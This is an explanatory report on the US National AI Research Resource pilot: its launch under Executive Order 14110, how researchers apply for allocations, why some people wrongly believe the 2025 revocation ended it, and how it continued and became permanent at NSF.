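# Did the NAIRR pilot end when Biden's AI executive order was revoked?

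## What the NAIRR pilot is and how it began

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot is a US government programme that gives researchers and teachers access to computing, data and AI models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 started the pilot, which did not end when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research and leads the programme, is now making it a permanent part of its infrastructure, as Government Executive (2026) reported when NSF unveiled an operations centre for it in September 2026.

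The NAIRR pilot is a trial version of the NAIRR, a larger shared national infrastructure for AI research and teaching that its planners estimated would cost $2.6 billion over six years. NSF launched the pilot on 24 January 2024 with a planned term of two years.

### The shortage of computing

Much AI research needs more computing than a university group can afford. In *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the NAIRR Task Force quoted published estimates of the cost of training a single language model: about $50,000 for one with 110 million parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), $200,000 for 340 million and $1.6 million for 1.5 billion. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. These estimates are old, and the real cost depends on dataset size and the number of training runs.

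The task force, a group of experts that Congress had called for, found that computing power and data were concentrated in large companies, well-funded universities and national laboratories. It linked this to a "brain drain" from universities to a small set of corporations, and to a narrower range of people and ideas in the field. There were too few public research computers to meet demand. The task force put oversubscription at about 125 per cent for the one agency whose computing investments it used as a benchmark.

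### What the partners contribute

The pilot pools machines, data and services that its partners already run. At the launch, government partners offered computers including the Department of Energy's Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and several NSF-funded university machines, such as Frontera in Texas, according to Taylor (2024) in *NSF Launches AI Research Infrastructure Pilot*. NASA and the weather agency NOAA offered datasets.

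Nvidia and Microsoft made the two largest company pledges with a dollar figure. NSF lists $30 million in support from Nvidia, of which $24 million is computing on DGX Cloud, the company's AI cloud service. Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, along with access to AI models. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in model credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society, and Anthropic offered access to its Claude model for ten researchers working on climate change.

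All of this help is in kind, so the dollar figures presumably reflect the companies' own prices. The supply is also not guaranteed. Two years after the launch, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) listed DGX Cloud as "on pause".

Open datasets and open models are available directly on the pilot's web portal, according to NSF's brochure *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, and require no application. Researchers have to apply for computing time and for access to certain models. Successful applicants receive an allocation, which is a grant of computing time, cloud credits or model access for one research project or one class.

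### One application, from request to use

In their training slides, *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) reproduce a request that they rate as excellent. The team making the request wanted to train a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can adapt) and then test variations on it, which it expected to take 200 training runs. One run in its earlier work had taken roughly 500 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip on which most AI training runs.

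The team asked for 50,000 GPU-hours on Anvil, at Purdue University, and 25,000 hours on the Intel processors of Voyager, at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. These totals would match an even split of the runs, with 100 runs of 500 hours each on Anvil and 100 runs of 250 hours each on Voyager.

A request like this starts with a proposal of at most three pages. Applicants describe their scientific goal, how much computing and storage they expect to use, the technical support they need, and their experience. They can submit at any time, but reviewers take up proposals about once a month, with a soft deadline on the 15th. At least two reviewers read each proposal and judge whether the project fits the pilot's research priorities and needs its resources, whether the plan is feasible and ready to start, whether the team has the necessary expertise, and whether the amount requested is reasonable.

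A committee with a representative from every resource provider then assigns the selected projects to particular machines or services, and it may change the quantity or the machine requested. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to be hidden from the companies. Dahan tells applicants to expect an answer within three months, though according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a request that arrives by the 15th typically gets a decision by the end of the following month. Setting up access takes another one to three weeks. The team then has twelve months to use its hours, and it must send the pilot progress reports and a final report and make its results public.

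Weak arithmetic is a common reason for failure. In another of the samples, a team asked for 18,000 hours on nodes with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU-hours, and justified this with earlier experiments that had used between 500 and 2,000, without explaining the increase. Michael and Middelkoop urge applicants to show their math, although one of their model answers contains an arithmetic error. It prices a month of OpenAI's GPT-4o at $1,335 and asks for $16,000 for the year. AI companies bill by the token, a chunk of text, and at the stated rates, 50 million input tokens at $5 per million and 75 million output tokens at $15 per million come to $1,375 a month.

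The pilot does not pay salaries or other research costs, which applicants must cover with funding they already hold. Applicants must also work at an eligible organisation in the United States, but for most resources they do not have to be citizens.

The pilot's allocations support both advanced research and undergraduate teaching. Bates, in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, describes an allocation of 5,000 hours on the Lonestar system in Texas to David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry and was training AI to model how antibodies and other proteins interact. Southern Oregon University, which has few computers of its own, got access to a cloud system at Indiana University so that undergraduates could learn basic machine learning.

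### From Congress to the executive order

Bates traces the idea to a letter to the research community about the need for a national AI infrastructure. Congress took up the idea in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. In its section 5106, now part of the U.S. Code, Congress directed NSF to set up a task force in coordination with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The task force had to investigate whether a NAIRR was feasible and advisable, and propose a roadmap for creating and sustaining one.

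Congress also defined NAIRR in the same section, as a system giving researchers and students across scientific fields access to computing and AI-ready datasets in the same place, along with teaching tools and user support. This fairly describes what the pilot later offered on a small scale. But Congress had ordered a study, and section 5106 did not require anyone to build or try out a NAIRR.

The task force had twelve members, four each from government, universities and private organisations. It began on 10 June 2021, held 11 public meetings and consulted 65 experts. It released an interim report in May 2022 and its final report on 24 January 2023, the same day the White House published *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023).

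The NAIRR Task Force judged a NAIRR both feasible and advisable. It budgeted $2.6 billion, of which $2.25 billion would go to computing, data and other resources, and most of the rest to an independent body running the service from day to day. Congress would first have to authorise and fund the project, and the task force expected about two years to pass between the start of the programme and the first real service. To get resources to researchers sooner, it added the option of a pilot that would run in parallel with the main construction. The task force dissolved in April 2023 because Congress had set it to end 90 days after its final report.

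By the autumn of 2023, NAIRR had a definition in law, a detailed plan and a suggestion for a pilot, but no instruction to start. Biden gave that instruction on 30 October, in section 5.2(a)(i) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). He directed the head of NSF to "launch a pilot program implementing the National AI Research Resource" within 90 days, "consistent with past recommendations of the NAIRR Task Force".

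The rest of the paragraph required NSF to find federal and private computing, data, software and training resources suitable for the pilot. The agencies it chose to work with had 45 days, until 14 December, to report what resources they could offer, their condition and format, the expertise that came with them, and their benefits and risks. In this paragraph, Biden set no end date for the pilot and assigned it no money.

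The order therefore gave the instruction and set the deadline for an idea that came from Congress and the task force. On 7 November 2023, eight days after the order, NSF gathered agencies, academics and companies to start designing the pilot. In its account of the meeting, NSF cited both the president's directive and the task force's plan from January.

### The launch in January 2024

The 90-day deadline, counted from 30 October 2023, fell on 28 January 2024. NSF launched the pilot four days earlier, on 24 January, exactly a year after the task force's final report. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who had co-chaired the task force and by then worked for NSF's director, told reporters that the pilot had come together on "a really ambitious timeline", as quoted in FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*.

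NSF had ten other federal agencies with it, among them NASA, the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense. Another 25 partners came from outside government: mostly technology companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and IBM, plus some non-profits and a philanthropic funder. In its launch announcement, NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, the agency divided the work into four focus areas:

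- NAIRR Open, for open AI research, with access through the portal and the allocation process.
- NAIRR Secure, for research on data that needs privacy and security protections, under the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy.
- NAIRR Software, for making the partners' different tools and platforms work together.
- NAIRR Classroom, for teaching, training and outreach.

NSF set the two-year term and called the pilot a "proof of concept", meaning that a working trial would help attract the much larger investment the full NAIRR needed and would inform its design. The pilot therefore had its own planned end date of January 2026 from the start, and NSF hoped that something bigger would replace it.

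Researchers could apply immediately. The first call ran until 1 March 2024 and offered projects of up to six months. According to the NAIRR Pilot's instructions, it favoured work on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", such as testing AI systems, making them easier to interpret, or hardening them against attack. The phrase comes almost word for word from the title of Biden's order and is probably the clearest sign of the order's influence on the subjects of the early projects. The call was also open to other subjects, including healthcare, the environment and education.

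The first 35 projects received their computing time on 6 May 2024, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). A broader call for twelve-month projects opened the same day, with monthly reviews. According to *NAIRR Program*, a page from ALCF, the computing facility at Argonne National Laboratory, the call would stay open until the pilot ended or the partners had committed all their available resources.

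## How people came to think the pilot had ended

The mistaken belief is that the NAIRR pilot ended because President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Someone who says this could mean any of three things:

- Trump abolished the pilot on 20 January 2025 by revoking the order.
- The revocation removed the pilot's legal basis, so NSF had to stop running it.
- Nobody closed the pilot, but it faded out over the following months as money and support dried up.

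The claim that the pilot was abolished conflicts with *Voltage Park Partners with US National Science Foundation* (Brooks, 2025), which reported in July 2025 that the cloud company Voltage Park had joined it. The claim that the pilot lost its legal basis depends on whether NSF ever needed Biden's order to run it. The claim that it faded depends on what it did during the rest of 2025 and in 2026.

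A limited search of news reports, research papers and Wikipedia found no reputable writer who said outright that the pilot ended when the order was revoked. Such a statement may exist, but there are no grounds for calling the belief widespread. Writers in early 2025 were more careful, though some of what they wrote was easy to misread.

### The first reports

Trump revoked the order late on a Monday, and early coverage was mostly about AI safety rules. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025), a summary published the next morning on the legal website Lawfare, did not mention NAIRR. Its subheading describes the revocation as reversing the creation of "infrastructure for testing frontier AI models". That presumably refers to the AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced AI systems, but NSF also calls NAIRR an infrastructure, and a hurried reader might confuse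 the two.

Axios wrote that programmes begun under Biden "now have an uncertain future", again without naming NAIRR. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, put NAIRR first in a short list of "major initiatives" from the order, but its story on the repeal did not say what would happen to any of them. The list is slightly imprecise, since Congress had defined NAIRR in law almost three years before Biden signed the order.

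An article by Caitlin Andrews for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contains both parts of the mistake. She wrote that work already completed under the order would probably stay in place, while "other efforts", such as proposed rules and companies' duty to report safety tests, "are halted as of 20 Jan." Further down, she wrote that the order had "established a National AI Research Resource center", but NAIRR had no such centre in January 2025. The pilot was neither a completed report nor a pending rule, so readers have to guess whether it was among the halted efforts.

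David Robusto of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, gave the fullest forecast in the group's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*, which he wrote in late January 2025. He sorted the results of Biden's order into standalone projects, guidelines, programmes and regulations. He expected the finished projects to survive and thought the rest "more vulnerable to dissolution".

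He reasoned from how civil servants usually behave when a new president repeals an order. They stop taking on new work, wind down whatever the new administration objects to, and return to normal once it has reaffirmed a programme. He concluded that the pilot "loses its incepting document" but was unlikely to close immediately. He expected staff to keep things largely as they were while the administration reviewed the programme, and thought existing projects could well run until the planned end in January 2026, though the pilot might not take new projects or start new contracts. This was a reasonable guess at the time, but in 2026 Dahan was still explaining to researchers how to apply.

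Robusto also wrote that the AI Safety Institute survived the repeal because the Commerce Department had created it under powers it had long held, whereas he called the pilot "EO-mandated". A reader could easily infer that NSF had no such powers, but Robusto did not discuss NSF's powers.

In February, Mosley (2025) told members of the Computing Research Association (CRA) in *The Trump Administration's First Weeks in Office* that the status of the pilot "is unclear". He warned that the "potential termination" of the pilot and the AI Safety Institute could have serious unintended consequences. This is the closest thing the search found to a claim that the pilot had ended, and Mosley said only that he did not know. He added that both programmes had strong support from both parties in Congress, and he expected the administration to decide their future as part of a wider AI strategy.

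There was also confusion about whether Trump had endorsed NAIRR. On 28 January, Axios (2025) reported that he had called for faster research through NAIRR in an executive order the previous week. Axios presumably meant his follow-up order on AI, in which Mosley found no mention of the pilot.

### The funding freeze

A week after the revocation, on 27 January, the White House budget office sent agencies a memo telling them to pause nearly all federal grants and loans. A judge blocked the pause the next afternoon, just before it was due to start, and the office withdrew the memo on 29 January. By then NSF had already called off that week's panels that review research applications. Mosley records that NSF did not update its guidance page until 2 February, when it confirmed that researchers could request payments.

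This affected some of the pilot's users. Axios' *Trump's cash freeze leaves tech, AI projects in limbo* (2025) described two NAIRR-backed projects, one to reduce AI models' bias against older people and one on AI's energy use. Both subjects were close to those the new administration had said it would stop funding. Benjamin Lee of the University of Pennsylvania, a leader of the energy project, thought the work might be safe because the administration still cared about AI's demand for power. His colleague Emma Strubell of Carnegie Mellon University was "extremely concerned".

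Lee and Strubell were talking about the subject of their own project, and neither said that the pilot was closing. The freeze was also separate from the revocation and had a different target. But they came at most nine days apart, and someone who remembers "Trump", "January" and "NAIRR projects in limbo" could easily confuse the two.

### How "unclear" can turn into "ended"

Small changes can turn these statements into the mistake. Robusto said in one sentence that the pilot had lost the document that started it and that it was unlikely to close immediately. Someone might repeat only the first point, as "the pilot lost its founding document", and the next person might reword this as "the pilot lost its legal basis". That is a different claim, because the document that starts a programme need not be the one that permits it. A reader who accepts it could easily conclude that the pilot had to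 stop.

Mosley's warning is even easier to misread, because without the word "potential" it is a warning about the termination of the pilot. From MeriTalk's list, a reader could conclude that because NAIRR was an initiative of the order and Trump repealed the order, Trump also repealed NAIRR. That reasoning wrongly assumes that everything a president starts by an order stops when a successor revokes it.

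Forecasts can also mislead people who read them later. In January 2025, "unlikely to close immediately" was reassuring, but someone who reads it in 2026 and has seen no later news may well take it to mean that the pilot closed some time afterwards.

These are reconstructions of how the error could arise, and there is no record of any particular person making it in this way.

### Biden's name and the planned end date

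Coverage of the launch had tied the pilot closely to Biden. ETCentric's headline was *Big Tech Onboard to Advance President Biden’s NSF AI Pilot*, and Taylor wrote that NSF had launched the pilot in response to a requirement in Biden's order. NSF encouraged this association in its launch announcement, which quoted Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, as saying that the pilot "makes progress on President Biden's goal" of advancing responsible AI.

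All of this was accurate. It is good evidence of who started the pilot, and it explains why people would expect a hostile successor to close it. But it is weak evidence of what the pilot needed to continue, since NSF and its partners supplied the machines and did the work. The same announcement includes a statement from IBM's head of research, Darío Gil, supporting the CREATE AI Act, a bipartisan bill that would establish the full NAIRR in law.

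That bill may also have caused confusion. Members of Congress reintroduced it in the spring of 2025, and CRA's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) warned that it faced "new challenges" under the Trump administration. In June, *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) described NAIRR as a "nascent" effort that Congress had not fully authorised in law or funded. A reader who learns that Congress still has to establish NAIRR may reasonably conclude that no NAIRR exists. That was true of the full version, but the pilot had been running without the bill since January 2024.

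NSF set the pilot's planned end date of January 2026 almost a year before Trump took office. If the pilot had stopped then, it would have been because of NSF's schedule, not the revocation. But someone who looks the pilot up later will see that the order was revoked in January 2025 and that the pilot was due to end a year later, and may assume that one caused the other.

A wrong date in one news story could add to the confusion. In its report on the operations centre, Government Executive wrote that NAIRR "was set to expire in January 2026" and dated the AI Action Plan, the policy document in which the Trump administration backed NAIRR, to July 2026. The plan came out in July 2025, during the pilot's original term. The wrong date makes it look as though the pilot lapsed in January and the administration revived it six months later.

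### The grant terminations of 2025

The belief that the pilot faded away probably comes mostly from NSF's cancellation of research grants. NSF (2025) published its priorities on 18 April and ended awards that did not fit them, including awards on diversity, environmental justice and misinformation. Within days it had cancelled about 430 grants worth about $328 million, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reported that the total had passed 1,700 by late May. The Guardian (2025) later put it at nearly 2,000, of which 420 were active again, some because of a court order in June.

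Some of these grants were for work on AI. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant she had considered "totally safe", for teaching the public about AI. NSF gave her no official reason, but in *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards*, she told Miller and Zimmer (2025) that she suspected the cause was the word "misinformation" in the project's summary. IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* mentions a computer scientist who was studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information, and other researchers who were helping people spot deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings made with AI).

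Deepfake detection is also among the subjects Bates lists for NAIRR pilot projects. NSF was therefore cancelling grants on a subject that its own pilot supported, and a reader could mistake the cancellations for the end of the pilot. However, neither Nextgov/FCW nor Miller and Zimmer mentioned NAIRR in their reports. Most of the cancelled grants also came from parts of NSF that don't lead the pilot. About 1,100 of the grants on NSF's list in late May were from its directorates for science education and for the social sciences.

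Grants are also separate from allocations. A grant pays for salaries, equipment and travel, and NSF can cancel it without affecting the pilot's machines. The terminations could still have hurt individual users, since an allocation does not pay for their staff. A professor who lost a grant might keep 50,000 GPU-hours but have no money for the student who was going to use them. That would hurt the professor's project, but the pilot would still be open to everyone else.

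NSF's reasons for the cuts do not suggest that the pilot was a target either. In its guidance on the new priorities, the agency listed AI first among the administration priorities it would continue to focus on. In his 2026 budget proposal, Trump asked Congress to cut NSF by $4.9 billion, or 56 per cent, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), but Greenfieldboyce (2025) quotes a line that keeps funding for AI research "at current levels".

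The proposed cut did threaten the wider supply of public computing. Dan Stanzione, who runs the Texas Advanced Computing Center, told Axios that a new supercomputing facility under construction near Austin "could potentially just stay a shell". His centre also provides machines to the pilot, so it was reasonable to worry about the pilot's future. But Congress had not passed the budget, the new facility had not opened, and the pilot was running on existing computers.

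Similar names may have added to the confusion. FedScoop reported that NSF had decided not to renew AI2ES, one of its first National AI Research Institutes. These university research centres belong to a separate programme from the National AI Research Resource, though the two names differ by only one word. NSF said it remained committed to the institutes as a whole.

Bad news about NSF continued well after the pilot's planned end date. Grant Witness (2026), a group that tracks cancelled research grants, recorded 18 grants suspended at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2026 and further terminations in May. Anyone who followed NSF only through such stories could reasonably have assumed that the pilot had ended too. But Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025), which covered the pilot itself, had described NAIRR in September 2025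 as an exception to the cuts, a programme "still pushing forward".

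## What revoking an executive order ends and what it leaves in place

The belief that the pilot ended with Biden's order depends on a short argument:

1. Executive Order 14110 created the NAIRR pilot.
2. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025.
3. Whatever an executive order creates ends when a president revokes the order.
4. So the pilot ended on 20 January 2025.

The three premises imply that the pilot ended, so if it carried on, at least one of them is wrong. The premise that Biden's order was revoked is true, since the order is item (ggg) on the list of revoked orders in section 2 of Trump's Executive Order 14148, as printed in the Federal Register (2025). The premise that the order created the pilot is only partly true, and the general rule that things end when the order behind them is revoked is false.

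### Who created the pilot

A president can use an executive order to create a body directly or to direct an agency to set something up. The Biden administration's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Executive Order 14110, did both. The words "There is established" in section 12 were enough to create the White House AI Council, a group of senior officials who would coordinate AI policy. The order also directed the head of NSF to launch the NAIRR pilot, which NSF then had to design, find partners for and open to researchers.

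Biden set the deadline, but NSF created the pilot, so whether the pilot could continue after the revocation depended on what NSF was allowed to do without the order. The council, by contrast, had no basis apart from section 12, and the third premise is roughly right for a body like that.

### Instruction, authority and money

A federal programme can depend on an instruction and legal authority to run it, and on money or other resources. Revoking an executive order removes the instruction, but it removes the authority only if that came from the order. It does not remove the programme's funding, because only Congress can appropriate money.

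Biden's order told NSF to launch a pilot, which NSF did 362 days before the revocation, and revoking the order did not undo the launch. The order also said that the programme "shall pursue the infrastructure, governance mechanisms, and user interfaces" for a first attempt at joining up computing, data, models and training. That continuing instruction lapsed on 20 January 2025, after which NSF could have redesigned or closed the pilot without disobeying a presidential order.

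The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* argues that the repeal itself had little practical effect because agencies had essentially finished the tasks Biden set. That is fair for one-off tasks such as writing a report, but it slightly understates the change for the pilot, since NSF no longer had a duty to keep the pilot going.

NSF's authority came from Congress. An executive order has legal force only when the president draws on the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated, as the Congressional Research Service guide *Executive Orders* explains (Richards, 2021). Congress also gives agencies their power to make grants, usually in the law that set up the agency, according to *One Bad NOFO?*, a study of how agencies use grants to govern AI (Bateyko and Levy, 2025).

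Three laws are relevant to NSF:

- In the National Science Foundation Act of 1950, as later amended, Congress authorises and directs NSF to "foster and support the development and use of computer" and other scientific methods, primarily for research and education.
- In the National Science Foundation Authorization Act of 1998, Congress listed investment in "shared-use research platforms" among the agency's core strategies.
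- In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NSF to fund AI research and education and to ensure adequate access to the infrastructure for it. This may include new computing resources and partnerships with companies for cloud computing.

The last of these comes close to describing the pilot. It is in a different part of the act from section 5106, where Congress asked only for a study of NAIRR. None of the three laws requires NSF to run this particular pilot, but together they give it ample power to do so without an executive order. Robusto was therefore right that the order that started the pilot was gone, but the pilot still had a legal basis.

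Trump left these powers intact when he revoked the order. In section 4 of Executive Order 14148, he wrote that nothing in it should "impair or otherwise affect" the authority that agencies hold by law. Biden had put the same clause in section 13 of his order. This wording is standard, but it establishes that NSF kept its powers.

An executive order cannot draw funds from the Treasury beyond what Congress has appropriated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024). Biden made his entire order "subject to the availability of appropriations" and set aside no money for the pilot. NSF therefore had to cover its own costs with money Congress had already given it, and its partners contributed in kind. The revocation did not cut off NSF's funding or the partners' contributions.

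Congress can withhold money for carrying out an executive order that is still in force. Richards gives the example of a Legal Examining Unit in the federal personnel office, which Franklin Roosevelt ordered in 1943. In a series of spending laws between 1997 and 2009, Congress barred the use of any funds to establish the unit. In January 2025, by contrast, the NAIRR pilot had authority and resources but no order requiring it.

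### Why work done under an order can outlast it

Revoking an executive order does not automatically cancel everything agencies have done under it, so presidents need to order that cancellation separately. Richards describes how Barack Obama revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on how agencies make regulations. In the same document, Obama told agencies to rescind the rules, guidelines and policies that put Bush's orders into effect.

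On his first day in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14154, on energy, which revoked a list of Biden's climate orders and added that "any offices established therein are abolished". It also ended the American Climate Corps, a jobs programme, and told officials to dispose of the money for abolished programmes and end related contracts quickly, according to the National Law Review. Executive Order 14148, which he signed the same day, contains no similar language about Biden's AI order or the programmes that came from it.

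Government contractors faced this question in practice because their contracts contained clauses that agencies had written to carry out some of the revoked orders. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *President Trump Rescinds 78 Executive Orders and Presidential Memorandums* (2025) that the full impact would not be known until agencies began rescinding the rules and policies themselves, which in some cases has taken months or years.

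### What Trump told officials to do

Executive Order 14148 covers far more than AI. In its opening section, Trump complained about diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", and did not mention AI. In Section 3(a), he told agencies to take immediate steps to end what he called "unlawful and radical DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

For everything else, section 3(b) required the directors of two White House bodies, the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, to review all government actions taken under the revoked orders. They then had to take the steps needed to "rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate". There would have been nothing to review if those actions had already ended, so this is good evidence that Trump's White House did not accept the third premise.

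Three days later, on 23 January, Trump signed a second order that dealt only with AI. The Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prints it as Executive Order 14179. Section 5(a) works in steps:

1. Trump's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser review everything agencies did under Biden's AI order.
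2. With the agencies concerned, they identify any action that conflicts with the new AI policy or may be an obstacle to it.
3. The heads of those agencies suspend, revise or rescind these actions, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".
4. If an agency cannot finish this immediately, it grants whatever exemptions the existing rules allow in the meantime.

The reviewers had to apply the policy in section 2, which is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Neither order names NAIRR or NSF.

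Both reviews covered the pilot because NSF had launched it under Biden's order, and either could have led to its closure. The laws that allow NSF to support research computing do not require it to run this pilot, so the reviewers could have marked the pilot as an obstacle and NSF's director could then have ended it. Trump could also have told NSF directly to end it.

A hostile reviewer might have objected to parts of the pilot. Its first call had favoured work on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", and some projects dealt with bias, while Trump wrote in the new order that AI systems should be free from "engineered social agendas". But giving American researchers more computing power fits a policy of AI dominance. Agencies could also revise an action instead of rescinding it, so a reviewer who disliked some of the projects could have changed the research priorities and kept the computing resources.

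The Council on Foreign Relations described three possible results of the review. The administration might keep the Biden-era measures that supported American leadership and remove those it considered burdensome, repeal all the main ones and start again, or repeal them without replacing them. The result for the pilot was close to the mildest of these, as the administration backed NAIRR in its AI Action Plan in July 2025. But nobody could have inferred that result from the text of either order in January.

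### Three other results of Biden's order

Other projects linked to Executive Order 14110 went through the same revocation, and what happened to them varied a good deal.

In section 4.2 of the order, Biden told the Commerce Department to make companies report on the most powerful AI models they were developing, including their training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and their safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters would have to report those too. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

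The Commerce Department began with a mandatory one-off survey on 26 January 2024. On 11 September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which the Federal Register (2024) published for comment. The department's authority came from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The earlier Executive Order 13603 had already delegated that power to the department.

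Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, considered the legal basis for the proposed reporting rule sound, although critics called it a misuse of an emergency law. He expected the reporting requirements to stay unless the next administration scrapped the proposal. Commerce never finalized the rule. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the instruction to write the rule, and on the same day he froze new rules until one of his appointees had approved them, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

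Biden's order also required the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to tell agencies how to use AI. OMB issued memorandum M-24-10, on managing the risks of agencies' own AI systems, in March 2024, and M-24-18, on buying AI, that autumn. Both were still in place after the revocation. Two days later, the law firm Wiley told clients in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) to watch for whether OMB would revoke or update them.

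Section 5(b) of Trump's second order gave OMB 60 days to revise both memoranda as necessary to fit the new policy. OMB instead replaced them in April 2025 with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it.

Even so, agencies still have to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) bases this duty on memorandum M-25-21, an order from Trump's first term, and the Advancing American AI Act. OMB could rewrite its memoranda in a few months, but only Congress can remove a duty set by law.

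The AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It had about 30 employees when Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) reported that its future was in doubt. As Robusto had noted, the institute's legal basis was Commerce's own powers.

In June 2025 Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it within NIST. The president of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had been renegotiated and were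 still in effect, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The centre survived but did not gain much influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described it as sidelined and short of money and authority, and said it played only a marginal part in the government's decisions to restrict particular AI models. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) had a draft bill that would write the centre's duties into law and allow a study of whether it needs more authority.

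### Why the results differed

The reporting rule failed because it was unfinished, not because Commerce lacked legal authority. Commerce had the Defense Production Act behind it, arguably a firmer basis than many programmes have. But Trump had withdrawn the instruction to complete the rule, and his administration was arguing that Biden's order placed too heavy a burden on AI companies. Without further work the rule would never take effect, so nobody had to abolish it.

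If Commerce had finished the regulation in 2024, repealing it would have been harder. A new president can revoke orders and have agencies withdraw guidance immediately, but repealing a finished regulation requires a set procedure that can take a long time, according to the Congressional Research Service analysis quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*. The OMB memoranda were guidance, so OMB could replace them quickly once Trump asked for changes.

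The AI Safety Institute and the NAIRR pilot were already operating under legal authority that did not come from Biden's order, so revoking the order did not close them. The administration would have had to decide separately to close either one, and it found uses for both.

The Trump administration's preferences probably explain most of these results. It wanted fewer duties on companies and had reasons to want model testing and research computing. The legal position also mattered because it meant that if officials did nothing, the reporting rule would remain a proposal and the pilot would keep running.

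## What happened to the pilot after January 2025

The pilot kept running and taking new projects after the revocation, and it continued past its planned end date of January 2026. On 1 September 2026 NSF announced a $35 million award for a centre that will run NAIRR after the pilot phase.

### New projects between January and July 2025

The NAIRR Pilot kept taking applications after Biden's order was revoked in January 2025. It posted a guide to writing requests on 31 March and held monthly office hours for people with questions about the open call. In UIDP's *NAIRR and Beyond* (2025), a briefing for a network of universities and companies, Holten Stringer told researchers on 29 April that they could "apply now".

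The pilot's own figures suggest that it was accepting new projects in 2025, not just taking applications. In April 2025 the NAIRR Pilot listed more than 340 research projects and 36 classroom awards, in 40 states and Washington, D.C. By July, 18 months after the launch, it had connected over 400 research teams and educators in 48 states, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). The pilot probably could not have reached eight more states without taking new projects.

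The April figures may have been a few months old, so this does not show exactly when the new projects were added. But the count of research projects was close to 600 by December, so the forecast that the pilot might stop taking new ones was wrong.

On 10 June, NSF also gave the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC) extra funding to help the 30 pilot projects that had time on its Bridges-2 machine. Each project would get a PSC staff member as a collaborator, plus help with data transfer, security and managing its allocation.

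Voltage Park, the cloud company that joined in July, offered one million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to NSF. That would cover 20 requests of 50,000 GPU-hours, the amount the foundation-model team in the training slides wanted on Anvil.

NSF had already told Congress in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, part of its 2026 budget request, that it would "continue to support" the pilot. It justified this by noting that officials drawing up a research strategy had named infrastructure for AI researchers as one of the new administration's priorities. NSF asked for $655 million for AI across the agency, slightly more than the $636 million in its 2024 plan. However, AI funding for the directorate that runs the pilot would fall from $342 million to $285 million.

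### What the AI Action Plan recommended

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered in January. The full text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The White House praised Trump for rescinding Executive Order 14110, which it said had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". In the same chapter, it recommended expanding the pilot that Biden had started with that order. Evidently, the administration did not think revoking the order meant ending the pilot.

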